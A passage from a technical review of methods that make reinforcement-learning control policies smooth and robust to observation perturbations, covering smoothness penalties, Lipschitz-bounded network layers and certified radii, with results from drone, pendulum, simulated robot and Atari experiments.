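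Zhang and colleagues also avoid the common term "certified defense" for this kind of training, because it cannot provide certificates for unseen data. They point out that image classification has the same limitation, since certified accuracy there refers to a fixed set of test images. Those results are still useful evidence about new images of the same kind. The analogy is weaker for a policy, because its actions determine which observations come next. If an attack changes one action, the agent may then enter states that it rarely visits on its own, where the share of certified actions measured in ordinary play may not hold.

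## What do smoothness penalties on actions and gradients guarantee?

Robotics researchers often penalise sensitivity to smooth a policy's motor commands rather than to defend against attacks. Policies trained in simulation tend to send motors rapidly oscillating commands, which waste power and wear out the hardware. Simple penalties discourage this by comparing the policy's actions at neighbouring observations or by penalising its slope. They need no output ranges, only some extra evaluations of the network during training. Several of the papers proposing these penalties describe them in terms of Lipschitz constants, but none of those papers proves an upper bound on one.

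### Comparing two actions

The best-known method is CAPS, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It subtracts two penalties from the ordinary training objective J:

J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖₂ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖₂.

The temporal penalty compares the actions at two successive states. The spatial penalty compares the action at sₜ with the action at s̄ₜ, a copy of sₜ with Gaussian noise added. Suppose the pendulum's torque is 0.5 at one step and 0.8 at the next, and a noisy copy of the first observation gives 0.6. The temporal penalty is then 0.3 and the spatial penalty 0.1, before weighting.

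Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone, where the policy controls the motors so that the drone rotates at the speeds a pilot requests. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose oscillating commands could overheat the motors, and with PID control, the standard non-learned method. The smoothness score averages the frequencies in the command signal, weighted by their strength, so a lower score means less rapid oscillation.

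| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent higher. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents could fly, whereas the Neuroflight figures come from its best agent. The two controllers had different rewards, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. Mysore and colleagues also trained PPO agents in simulation on the same reward, with and without CAPS. The agents with CAPS tracked about as well as those without it, but with weaker and smoother motor signals, and their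 peak motor use stayed below 20 per cent.

On the simulated pendulum, CAPS cut the smoothness score of a DDPG policy from 0.0476 to 0.0071, but the average return fell from −146 to −188. A loss is expected because the best policy for a pendulum with a weak motor has to switch abruptly.

### Choosing the neighbouring state

Random noise rarely finds the most damaging nearby observation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, search for it instead. Their penalty for a policy that outputs the command directly is

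E_s [ max ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖₂² ],

where the maximum covers every s̃ within ε of s. The search takes ten steps of gradient ascent, so this penalty closely resembles the sampled version of SA-MDP. In four simulated robot tasks, it raised the average return of policies trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. In two tasks with perturbed observations, the return also fell more slowly as the perturbations grew. The adversarial perturbations in that test came from the same ten-step search as in training, so they would miss whatever the training had missed.

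The noise in CAPS has a fixed size, which may be too large for one measurement and too small for another. L2C2, a method that Kobayashi (2022) proposed in *L2C2*, scales the perturbation to the distance the system travels in one step:

s̃ = s + (s′ − s)u,

where s′ is the next state and u contains a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each measurement. These points fill a box with s at its centre and s′ at one corner. A measurement that stays the same from one step to the next is therefore never perturbed, although its sensor could still be wrong. The penalty is the average of

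D(π(s), π(s̃)) / d(s, s̃).

D is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two action distributions differ. d is the size of the perturbation relative to the step from s to s′. A similar term with a smaller weight smooths the value function.

Kobayashi first constrains the largest value of this ratio in each box, then replaces it with the average because finding the largest value takes too much computation. Even a limit on the largest value would not be a Lipschitz bound. D is a squared distance, so the limit would allow the policy to change in proportion to the square root of the perturbation, and a square root is infinitely steep at zero.

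In four simulated tasks with noisy sensors, L2C2 matched or exceeded the return of the unpenalised policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it raised the return from 1,562 to 2,092. CAPS scored 762 there and made the commands almost constant in most of the tasks. Kobayashi attributes this to excessive smoothing, but took the weights for CAPS from its published code without tuning them for these tasks.

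### Penalising changes of direction

The temporal penalty in CAPS also discourages useful movement, because a steady increase in torque costs as much as the same amount of back-and-forth. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise changes in the rate at which the action changes. With Δaₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, the penalty in their method, Grad-CAPS, is

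‖Δaₜ − Δaₜ₊₁‖₂ · tanh(‖1/(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁ + ξ)‖₂),

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the torque goes from −1 to 0 to +1, the two changes are equal and the penalty is zero. If it goes from −1 to +1 and back to −1, the penalty is 4. The temporal penalties of CAPS for these sequences add up to 2 and 4.

The tanh factor is meant to make the penalty work equally well for large and small actions. But for a single motor with commands between −1 and 1, the factor varies only between 0.46 and 1, so the penalty is still much smaller for small oscillations than for large ones.

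On the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, Grad-CAPS scored 13,092 points, compared with 13,060 without a penalty and 10,126 with CAPS. It reduced the average change between successive commands by only 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for CAPS. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS scored higher than both CAPS and the policy trained without a penalty, and it reduced the average change between commands by about a third.

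A temporal penalty does not measure sensitivity to perturbations. For example, a pendulum may swing close to a switching line without ever crossing it, so its torque stays constant and both temporal penalties are zero. A small sensor error could still put the observation on the other side of the line and reverse the torque.

The most recent of these methods, ASAP, combines a temporal penalty with a new kind of neighbouring state. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, treat two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. They add a second output to the policy network, π_P, which predicts the next action from the previous state. Training minimises

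L_RL + λ_S L_S + λ_P L_P + λ_T L_T,

where L_RL is the ordinary loss. L_S and L_P are both equal to ‖π(sₜ) − π_P(sₜ₋₁)‖₂², but L_S adjusts only the policy and L_P only the predictor. The temporal term L_T is a modified version of the Grad-CAPS penalty,

‖(aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁) / (tanh(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁) + ξ)‖₂².

Kwak and Hwang prove that similar states are never far apart if the noise in the environment is bounded. They make assumptions only about the environment, so their proof can't limit the slope of the network. If the environment has no randomness and the policy has stopped exploring, only one state can follow each state. A perfect predictor would then reduce L_S to zero no matter how steep the policy was.

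Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3 per cent for PPO and 27.9 per cent for SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions. In a separate simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, the average position error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. The table gives the PPO results on three robots, with the average return first and the smoothness score second.

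| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,434; 1.50 | 2,902; 1.71 | 2,654; 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,185; 1.26 | 2,362; 0.28 | 2,179; 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 1,393; 1.46 | 2,345; 1.34 | 2,014; 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,419; 1.12 | 2,737; 0.19 | 1,967; 0.34 |
| ASAP | 2,574; 1.09 | 2,691; 0.18 | 3,128; 0.35 |

CAPS did much better here than in Kobayashi's tests, and L2C2 did worse, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the algorithm and the weights. The returns also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 600 to 1,200 points. ASAP and Grad-CAPS are almost equally smooth on Hopper and Walker, and ASAP's clearest advantage is its higher return on Walker. Shen and colleagues, Kobayashi, Lee and colleagues, and Kwak and Hwang all tested their methods only in simulation.

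### Penalising the slope itself

For walking humanoid robots, researchers often penalise the gradient of the policy directly. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that uses the name "Lipschitz-constrained policies" for this approach. The version in *DAMP* (2026), a method for training humanoids to walk, adds the following term to PPO:

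E [ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖₂² ].

This measures how quickly the probability of an action changes as the observation changes. If the policy draws each command from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, averaging over the commands turns the penalty into

E [ ‖J(s)‖_F² ] / σ².

J(s) is the matrix of slopes of each mean command with respect to each measurement, and ‖J‖_F² is the sum of their squares. This sum is at least as large as the squared slope in the steepest direction, so the penalty covers all directions at each sampled state. Training can also reduce the penalty by increasing σ, which leaves the mean command as steep as before. If the finished robot uses the mean command without noise, increasing σ doesn't make the robot less sensitive.

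### A steep jump with a small penalty

All these penalties are averages over sampled states, whereas a Lipschitz bound must hold at the steepest point and in the steepest direction. For example, a torque could be −1 on one side of a line and +1 on the other, rising between them along a ramp of width 0.001 with a slope of 2,000. If the noise in CAPS carries the observation onto or across the ramp at 1 per cent of visited states, the torque changes by at most 2 at those states and not at all elsewhere, so the average spatial penalty is at most 0.02.

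If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a gentle policy with a constant slope of 0.5 incurs the same spatial penalty as the steep policy, whose ramp has a slope of 2,000. The average size of the noise is 0.04, so the gentle policy's torque changes by 0.02 on average. An attacker who waits until the pendulum is next to the ramp can reverse the steep policy's torque with a perturbation of 0.001, which would change the gentle policy's torque by only 0.0005.

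Shen and colleagues' search would not solve this problem. The torque is flat on both sides of the ramp, so the gradient there is zero and a search that starts there does not move. The search can climb only if its random starting point lies on the ramp.

A gradient penalty distinguishes the two policies much better. If the visited states near the ramp are evenly spread, about one in 4,000 lies on it. The average squared slope is then about 1,000 for the steep policy and 0.25 for the gentle one. But 94 per cent of training batches of 256 states contain no state on the ramp, and the steep policy's penalty on those batches is zero. If the ramp lies just outside the visited states, the penalty is always zero, even though a perturbation could still push an observation onto the ramp.

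High-dimensional observations make random noise even less informative. A random perturbation of an 84 by 84 pixel image has, on average, only about 1 per cent of its length in any given direction. If the policy is sensitive in only one direction, random noise changes the action on average about a hundredth as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. The chance that the noise has even half its length in that direction is less than one in 10³⁸². The problem is much milder for the pendulum, whose observation has three numbers, because a random perturbation has on average half its length in any given direction.

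A low average change limits how often large changes occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average change in torque is 0.02, the torque changes by 1 or more in at most 2 per cent of cases. This bound holds when the random noise is of the same kind as in the sample and each state is as common as it was there. An adversary can choose the perturbations that cause large changes, or steer the robot into states that the sample hardly covers.

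The penalties used by Mysore and colleagues reduce average differences, which may or may not lower the largest slope. They therefore overstate the effect when they write that the penalties in effect "minimize the temporal and spatial Lipschitz constants" around regions of interest.

### Smooth motion as the aim

Practitioners can reply that they never wanted a worst-case proof. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), the main purpose of earlier Lipschitz-constrained humanoid policies was to reduce oscillations in the robot's motion. Mysore and colleagues wanted to reduce power use, heat and wear, and they measured power directly in test flights.

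An average is the right measure for these purposes because energy use and wear accumulate over thousands of commands. One abrupt command in a hundred hardly affects the battery. A single wrong command matters much more if it can crash a drone, and a designer who needs to rule out such a command can't rely on a smoothness score.

Filtering the commands after training is an alternative, but it has its own risks. Mysore and colleagues tried it on a simple tracking task, where some filters caused slight oscillation and one made the controller fail completely. The network had learned to control a system that responds immediately, and the filter delayed the response.

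### Penalties on a proved bound

Training can also penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The simplest such bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can amplify a perturbation. Activation functions such as ReLU never amplify perturbations, so the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed this product. Anyone can compute the bound from the trained weights, and it holds for every observation.

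The product is often far too large, as Khromov and Singh's measurements showed. In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues introduced a tighter bound called LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of a relu always lies between 0 and 1. If a perturbation changes a neuron's input by z and its output by h, then h(z − h) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the method finds the smallest ρ for which some non-negative numbers tᵢ satisfy

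‖W₂h‖₂² − ρ‖δ‖₂² + 2 Σᵢ tᵢhᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) ≤ 0, where z = W₁δ,

for every δ and h. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so the change in the output, ‖W₂h‖₂, is at most √ρ times the size of the perturbation δ. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

The earlier example, relu(x) − relu(x), has a true Lipschitz constant of 0, but the norm product is 2 and LipSDP gives 1. LipSDP's bound is too high because it allows one neuron to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0, even though both receive the same input.

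In 2021, Pauli and colleagues incorporated this bound into training. One version of their method adds the bound to the loss and alternates between updating the weights and solving the semidefinite program. The program grows with the number of neurons, so this takes much more computation than multiplying norms.

### Cloning an expert with a bounded network

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply a penalty on the norm product to behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions of an expert. They measure perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, for which a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. They rescale each layer so that its norm equals softplus(cᵢ) = ln(1 + exp(cᵢ)), where cᵢ is a trainable number, and add

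λ max(∏ᵢ softplus(cᵢ) − L, 0)

to the imitation loss. The penalty disappears once the product falls to the chosen target L. This leaves the network free to use all the sensitivity that the target allows.

The table compares their method with ordinary cloning and with an adapted version of Shen and colleagues' penalty. Each entry gives the average return without perturbations, then the lowest of the average returns under random noise and two learned attacks. Perturbations have size 0.10 in CartPole and 0.03 in the other tasks.

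| Task | Target L | Ordinary cloning | Norm-product penalty | Shen and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 → 889 | 3,330 → 1,094 | 3,182 → 873 |
| Walker | 30 | 4,378 → 1,394 | 4,370 → 2,268 | 4,418 → 1,379 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 → 2,348 | 5,313 → 3,548 | 5,449 → 2,430 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 → 186 | 473 → 207 | 440 → 177 |

The norm-product penalty helped substantially on Walker and Humanoid and slightly on the other two tasks, with little loss of ordinary return. Lower targets generally made the policies more robust, but targets that were too low worsened performance on unperturbed observations. Shen and colleagues' penalty hardly helped, but Wu, Jin and colleagues used one fixed weight for it, and it might have helped more with a better-tuned weight.

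The certificates are much weaker than one would expect from these returns. If training on Hopper brings the product down to 50, a perturbation of 0.03 can change each motor command by at most 1.5, which is three quarters of the full range from −1 to 1. On Walker the limit is 0.9.

Wu, Jin and colleagues prove that, for a policy that chooses at random among m actions, the total variation distance between the action distributions with and without the perturbation is at most m²Lε/2. In CartPole, with two actions, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. A direct calculation shows that the difference between the network's two outputs changes by at most 2, which shifts the probability of either action by at most 0.46.

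They also show that, for random policies, the loss in discounted return is at most R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest change in the action distribution, where R_max is the highest reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and one point per step, as in CartPole, this factor is 10,000, but the discounted return can't exceed 100. Even the improved figure of 0.46 for the change in the action distribution gives a possible loss of 4,600. The bound is informative only when perturbations shift the action distribution by less than 0.01.

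The bound for deterministic policies requires a finite limit on how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the current state and action, as measured by total variation. No such limit exists in a simulator with deterministic physics, such as the one used for the three robots, because two different certain outcomes have a total variation distance of 1 however close together they are. The theorem therefore gives no certificate for the robots' returns, though the bound on their motor commands is unaffected.

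A penalty also can't guarantee the size of the final bound. If imitating the expert requires a steep policy, the imitation loss can outweigh the penalty and keep the bound above its target. The designer learns the actual bound only after training, and may have to retrain with a larger penalty weight. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) instead divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which fixes every layer's norm by construction.

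## How do networks with a built-in bound work, and how tight are they?

With a Lipschitz network, the designer chooses the bound before training, and it holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones at the start. The construction relies on a simple fact. If no layer of a network amplifies a perturbation, the whole network doesn't either. Barbara and colleagues use such layers, g₁ to g_L, to build a policy with the bound γ:

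κ(x) = √γ · g_L(… g₂(g₁(√γ · x)) …).

The two scalings each amplify a perturbation by √γ and the layers amplify it by at most 1, so the output changes by at most γ times the size of the perturbation. Scaling only the output by γ gives the same bound. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses this form in controllers that make a robot behave like a reference model. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change the bound, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) shifts the network's output this way to make it zero at the system's equilibrium.

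Training updates free parameters, and a formula turns them into weights that keep every layer 1-Lipschitz. The bound holds after every gradient step, so unmodified PPO, Q-learning or behaviour cloning can train the network. The designer doesn't have to tune a penalty weight to reach the target bound.

### From normalised to orthogonal weights

Spectral normalisation divides a matrix A of free parameters by its largest singular value s, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector:

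W = A/s.

The layer then has a norm of exactly 1, but it may shrink perturbations in some directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Both layers have norm 1, but together they shrink every perturbation to a tenth of its size. If a designer sets the bound to 4, the policy's slope will be at most 0.4. Software usually estimates s by power iteration, which can only underestimate it, so a strict certificate also needs an accurate value of s after training.

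The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer rescales each column of A separately:

W = AD, where Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |AᵀA|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of AᵀA measure how much the columns of A overlap. If they don't overlap at all, AOL simply divides each column by its length. The layer with factors 1 and 0.1 becomes one with factors 1 and 1, whereas spectral normalisation leaves it unchanged. If the columns do overlap, the formula shrinks them further, enough to keep the norm at or below 1. (Barbara and colleagues print D without the minus sign, which would not give a 1-Lipschitz layer.)

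A Cayley layer makes the weights exactly orthogonal. It takes any square matrix P and computes

A = P − Pᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Because Aᵀ = −A, WᵀW is the identity, so W preserves the length of every vector. In two dimensions, W is a rotation by 2·arctan(a), where a is the upper right entry of A.

### What the activations lose

Orthogonal weights solve only part of the problem, because multiplying layer norms also ignores what happens at the activation functions. In the earlier example relu(x) − relu(x), the product of norms was 2 although the output never changes. A useful function can suffer in the same way. The absolute value is

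|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but the weights (1, −1) into the two neurons and (1, 1) out of them each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. If both layers must have norm at most 1, the steepest multiple of |x| that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute is |x|/2. Half of the allowed slope is lost because the ReLU sets one of the two neurons to zero whenever the other is active.

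One remedy is to replace the ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. This activation passes every input through and changes only their order. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which a second layer of norm 1 can combine into |x|.

The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), keeps ordinary activations and bounds the weights on both sides of them together:

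g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here σ is an activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, such as relu or tanh. A Cayley transformation produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Setting Ψ = I and using the column vectors A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2 gives |x| exactly, with a proved bound of 1.

The proof uses the same property of activations as LipSDP. Let δ be a change in the layer's input and h the resulting change in the outputs of the activations, and write v = BᵀΨh. The property gives ‖Ψh‖² ≤ √2 v·δ. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the layer's output is

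2‖Ψh‖² − 2‖v‖² ≤ 2√2 v·δ − 2‖v‖² = ‖δ‖² − ‖δ − √2v‖²,

which is never more than ‖δ‖².

The factor Ψ handles another weakness of the norm product. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can make the product up to 1,000 times larger. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a three-layer digit classifier. The plain product was 26.78. Choosing the best rescaling of each neuron reduced it to 21.94, and a semidefinite method related to LipSDP gave a bound of 17.88, so rescaling alone accounted for more than half of the improvement.

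Sandwich bounds can still be loose, because they ignore biases. The function tanh(x) + tanh(x − 10) is never much steeper than 1, since the two neurons reach their greatest slopes at different places. But the same weights with equal biases would give a slope of 2, so a bound that ignores biases must be at least 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and tanh, this can make the bound for a single hidden layer too large by a factor that grows with the layer's width.

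### From action scores to a certified radius

When a policy chooses from a short list, a Lipschitz bound on its action scores gives a certified radius at every observation. As with smoothed Q-values, the radius depends on the margin g between the two best scores, but here the bound γ applies to the whole vector of scores instead of to each score separately. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ closes the gap fastest if it lowers the best score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, and even then the gap shrinks by at most √2 γ‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore

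r = g/(√2 γ).

With γ = 10 and a margin of 2, the action cannot change for any perturbation shorter than 0.14. Bounding each score separately by 10 would give only 0.10. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) describes the same use of the two highest scores for image classifiers. The calculation needs only the scores the network already computes.

A small γ doesn't ensure a large radius. Halving every score halves both the bound and the margin, so the radius stays the same. Training has to produce large margins while keeping the slope within the bound. When the network outputs a motor command instead of scores, a smaller bound always means a lower limit on how much the command can change.

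A PPO policy can also sample an action at random using the scores. A perturbation δ then changes the odds between any two actions by a factor of at most exp(√2 γ‖δ‖). For γ = 10 and ‖δ‖ = 0.01, the odds change by at most about 15 per cent, whatever the margin.

### The pendulum with a bound of 4

Barbara and colleagues trained pendulum policies with PPO, using either ordinary networks with four layers of 32 neurons or Sandwich networks with four layers of 21 neurons. The two types have about the same number of parameters. They trained ten policies for each setting and tested them from 1,024 random starting positions. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary networks and reused them unchanged for the Sandwich networks, so any advantage from tuning went to the ordinary networks.

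With a bound of 4, the average return was −157, compared with −153 for the unconstrained network. The bounded policy's decision boundaries were visibly smoother, but this reduced the return only slightly, even though the ideal policy switches abruptly.

When observations arrived two time steps (0.1 seconds) late, the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not. A delay works like a perturbation whose size is the distance the pendulum has moved in the meantime, which is small near the top. The researchers also attacked both policies with perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.11 at each step, using the known physics to search for sequences that minimised the return in four windows of 50 steps each. The unconstrained policy failed again, while the bounded one only oscillated slightly around the upright position.

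The bound partly explains this result. A perturbation of 0.11 can change the bounded policy's torque by at most 0.44 newton metres, whereas it could change the unconstrained policy's output from −1 to +1. Whether a change of 0.44 is harmless depends on the pendulum, and only the simulated attacks show that the policy still worked despite it.

The policies became steadily more tolerant of both delays and attacks as the bound decreased, up to a point. With a bound of 3, they performed worse even without perturbations. Barbara and colleagues suggest that no good policy for this task is that smooth.

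### Four architectures in Pong

For Pong, they compared the four kinds of layer with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN). The policy sees greyscale images and chooses between discrete paddle movements. Each setting has four networks with different random starting weights. Each network played 20 games under uniform noise and under projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. The last three columns give the smallest average perturbation that made the policy lose, so larger numbers are better. Dashes mark policies that lost without any attack.

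| Layer | Proved bound | Measured lower bound | Tightness | Reward | Noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | none | 738 | – | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral | 10 | 2.78 | 0.28 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral | 100 | 42.4 | 0.42 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | 0.30 | −16.9 | – | – | – |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 0.17 | 8.85 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
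| Cayley | 5 | 4.56 | 0.91 | 13.6 | 23.7 | 106 | 1.52 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 0.90 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 20 | 16.6 | 0.83 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 0.47 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 0.83 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 0.69 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 0.62 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
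| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 0.43 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

Barbara and colleagues give no unit for the attack sizes. The sizes are probably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, because noise of 18.7 would make no sense on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 plays almost as well as the CNN and withstands ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large. It withstands ℓ∞ attacks about five times as large, but random noise less than twice as large, since noise rarely points in a damaging direction. The ℓ2 attacks that beat the bounded policy tend to shift the apparent position of the opponent's paddle and hide the puck. They also alter the white walls, possibly because the network responds to a straight edge as it does to a paddle.

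No network with spectral normalisation or AOL layers and a bound of 20 or less learned to win. Barbara and colleagues blame the conservative bounds, which leave only very smooth policies. But the measured slopes don't fully support this explanation. The spectrally normalised network with a bound of 20 had a measured lower bound of 6.05 and scored −18.7, while a Sandwich network with a measured lower bound of 4.16 scored 17.5. The losing network was therefore steeper somewhere than the search found the winning one to be anywhere. A likely cause is that these layers shrink signals in most directions, which removes detail from the image and weakens the gradients used in training. Even with larger bounds, networks with these two kinds of layer learned extremely slowly.

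### Why the tightest network was not the most robust

At a bound of 10, Cayley has a tightness of 0.90 and Sandwich only 0.69, yet Sandwich scores higher and withstands all three kinds of perturbation better. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. Sandwich layers include every 1-Lipschitz linear layer as a special case, and their individual weight matrices can have norms above 1. They can represent the absolute value function with its full slope, for instance, while ReLU networks with norm-1 weights cannot.

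Low tightness may mean that the proof is loose, or that the policy is less steep than the bound allows. The Sandwich policy appears to solve the game with a slope of about 7, and a policy with a smaller slope is usually harder to attack. Cayley layers preserve the length of every perturbation except where an activation blocks it, which pushes the network's slope towards the bound whether or not the game requires it.

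The case for Sandwich is strongest when the bound is small. With a bound of 20, Cayley withstood larger ℓ2 attacks than Sandwich (129 compared with 99.2), and it also did so with bounds of 60 and 100.

Across architectures, the measured lower bound is a poor predictor of robustness. Spectral normalisation and Sandwich with a bound of 100 have almost the same value, but Sandwich withstands ℓ2 attacks twice as large. The CNN's value is 17 times higher than that of the spectrally normalised network, yet both lose to attacks of similar size. This is partly because a global constant measures only how steep the policy is at its steepest point, and partly because the attack size needed to make a policy lose also depends on how well it plays. With a bound of 60, the spectrally normalised policy scores only 1.2 without an attack, so even a small disturbance makes it lose.

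All these robustness figures come from attacks. The proved bounds would allow certified radii for individual actions, but Barbara and colleagues publish neither the margins nor any radii, and they don't certify any return. In Pong, they also used the simpler kind of attack, which ignores later reward, so an attacker that plans ahead might succeed with smaller perturbations.

### SortRL

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, present SortRL as a new network architecture, and their proof supports that description because the Lipschitz bound comes from the layers. SortRL also has a special training loss, but it only enlarges the margins between action scores. Barbara and colleagues nevertheless cite SortRL as an example of loss regularisation.

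Each neuron of a layer computes

xₖ = Σᵢ (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ · (the i-th largest entry of |x + bₖ|),

where x is the output of the previous layer, bₖ a vector of trainable biases and ρ a fixed number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With ρ = 0.3, which Nie and colleagues use, the largest entry has weight 0.7, the next 0.21, the next 0.063 and so on. Training changes only the biases. Adding a bias, taking absolute values and sorting cannot increase the largest change in any entry, and the weights add up to less than 1. A perturbation with ℓ∞ size ε therefore changes each action score by at most ε.

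The certified radius is the margin divided by 2 instead of √2, because under an ℓ∞ bound one score can fall by the full ε while another rises by ε. This radius directly covers small changes to every pixel, for which an ℓ2 bound is weak.

The architecture does not work with every training algorithm. Its layers' outputs are never negative, and they grow from layer to layer unless the network subtracts their average, which keeps drifting during reinforcement learning as the agent visits new states. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network first, record the actions it chooses in 50,000 or 100,000 states, and train the SortRL network to copy them. The loss adds a robustness term to the usual imitation loss. When the SortRL network chooses the same action as the ordinary network but its margin is below a threshold of about 2ε, this term pushes the margin up.

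The Atari results use an attack of ten gradient steps. The fourth column gives the highest score among the other agents compared, which include SA-MDP, RADIAL and WocaR.

| Game | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, 5/255 | Best other agent, 5/255 | SortRL actions certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,697 | 40,905 | 31,545 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
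| BankHeist | 1,324 | 1,318 | 1,183 | 99.69% |

SortRL's lead grew with larger perturbations. At 20/255 in Freeway, it scored 27.2 and the best curriculum-trained agent scored 21.2. In Jumper, a platform game with generated levels, SortRL scored 9.10 on its training levels with or without attacks of up to 40/255. On new levels it scored only about 4.7, but the attacks did not lower that score either. On four classic control tasks, SortRL lost reward more slowly than its PPO teacher as the attacks grew, though in two of them it earned slightly less reward without attacks.

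These scores may overstate robustness because they come from gradient attacks, and learned attackers have done far more damage to RADIAL and SA-MDP. The certified actions are stronger evidence, but the certificates may not hold in the video games, where Nie and colleagues add two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers. Linear layers can amplify a perturbation, so the architecture no longer guarantees the margin rule. Interval bound propagation through these two layers would restore a valid certificate. Nie and colleagues use it to make the layers robust, but they describe the count of certified actions only in terms of the margin rule. The percentages are valid only if the margins already include the output ranges of the linear layers.

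Nie and colleagues also prove that a policy loses no return if its radius is at least ε in every state. No useful policy with continuous observations can meet this condition in every possible state, because the action has to switch somewhere between an observation where the agent should go left and one where it should go right, and the radius is zero at the switch. A policy can still meet the condition in every state the agent actually visits, which is enough to certify the return.

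### LipsNet's adjustable slope

A single bound for all observations forces the designer to choose between smoothness in calm situations and fast reactions in critical ones. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, try to avoid this choice with a network whose Lipschitz constant adjusts during training. Their goal is to stop motor commands from fluctuating, as in the work on smoothness penalties. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, give the formula for its best-performing version:

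y = K(x) · f(x)/(‖∇f(x)‖ + ε).

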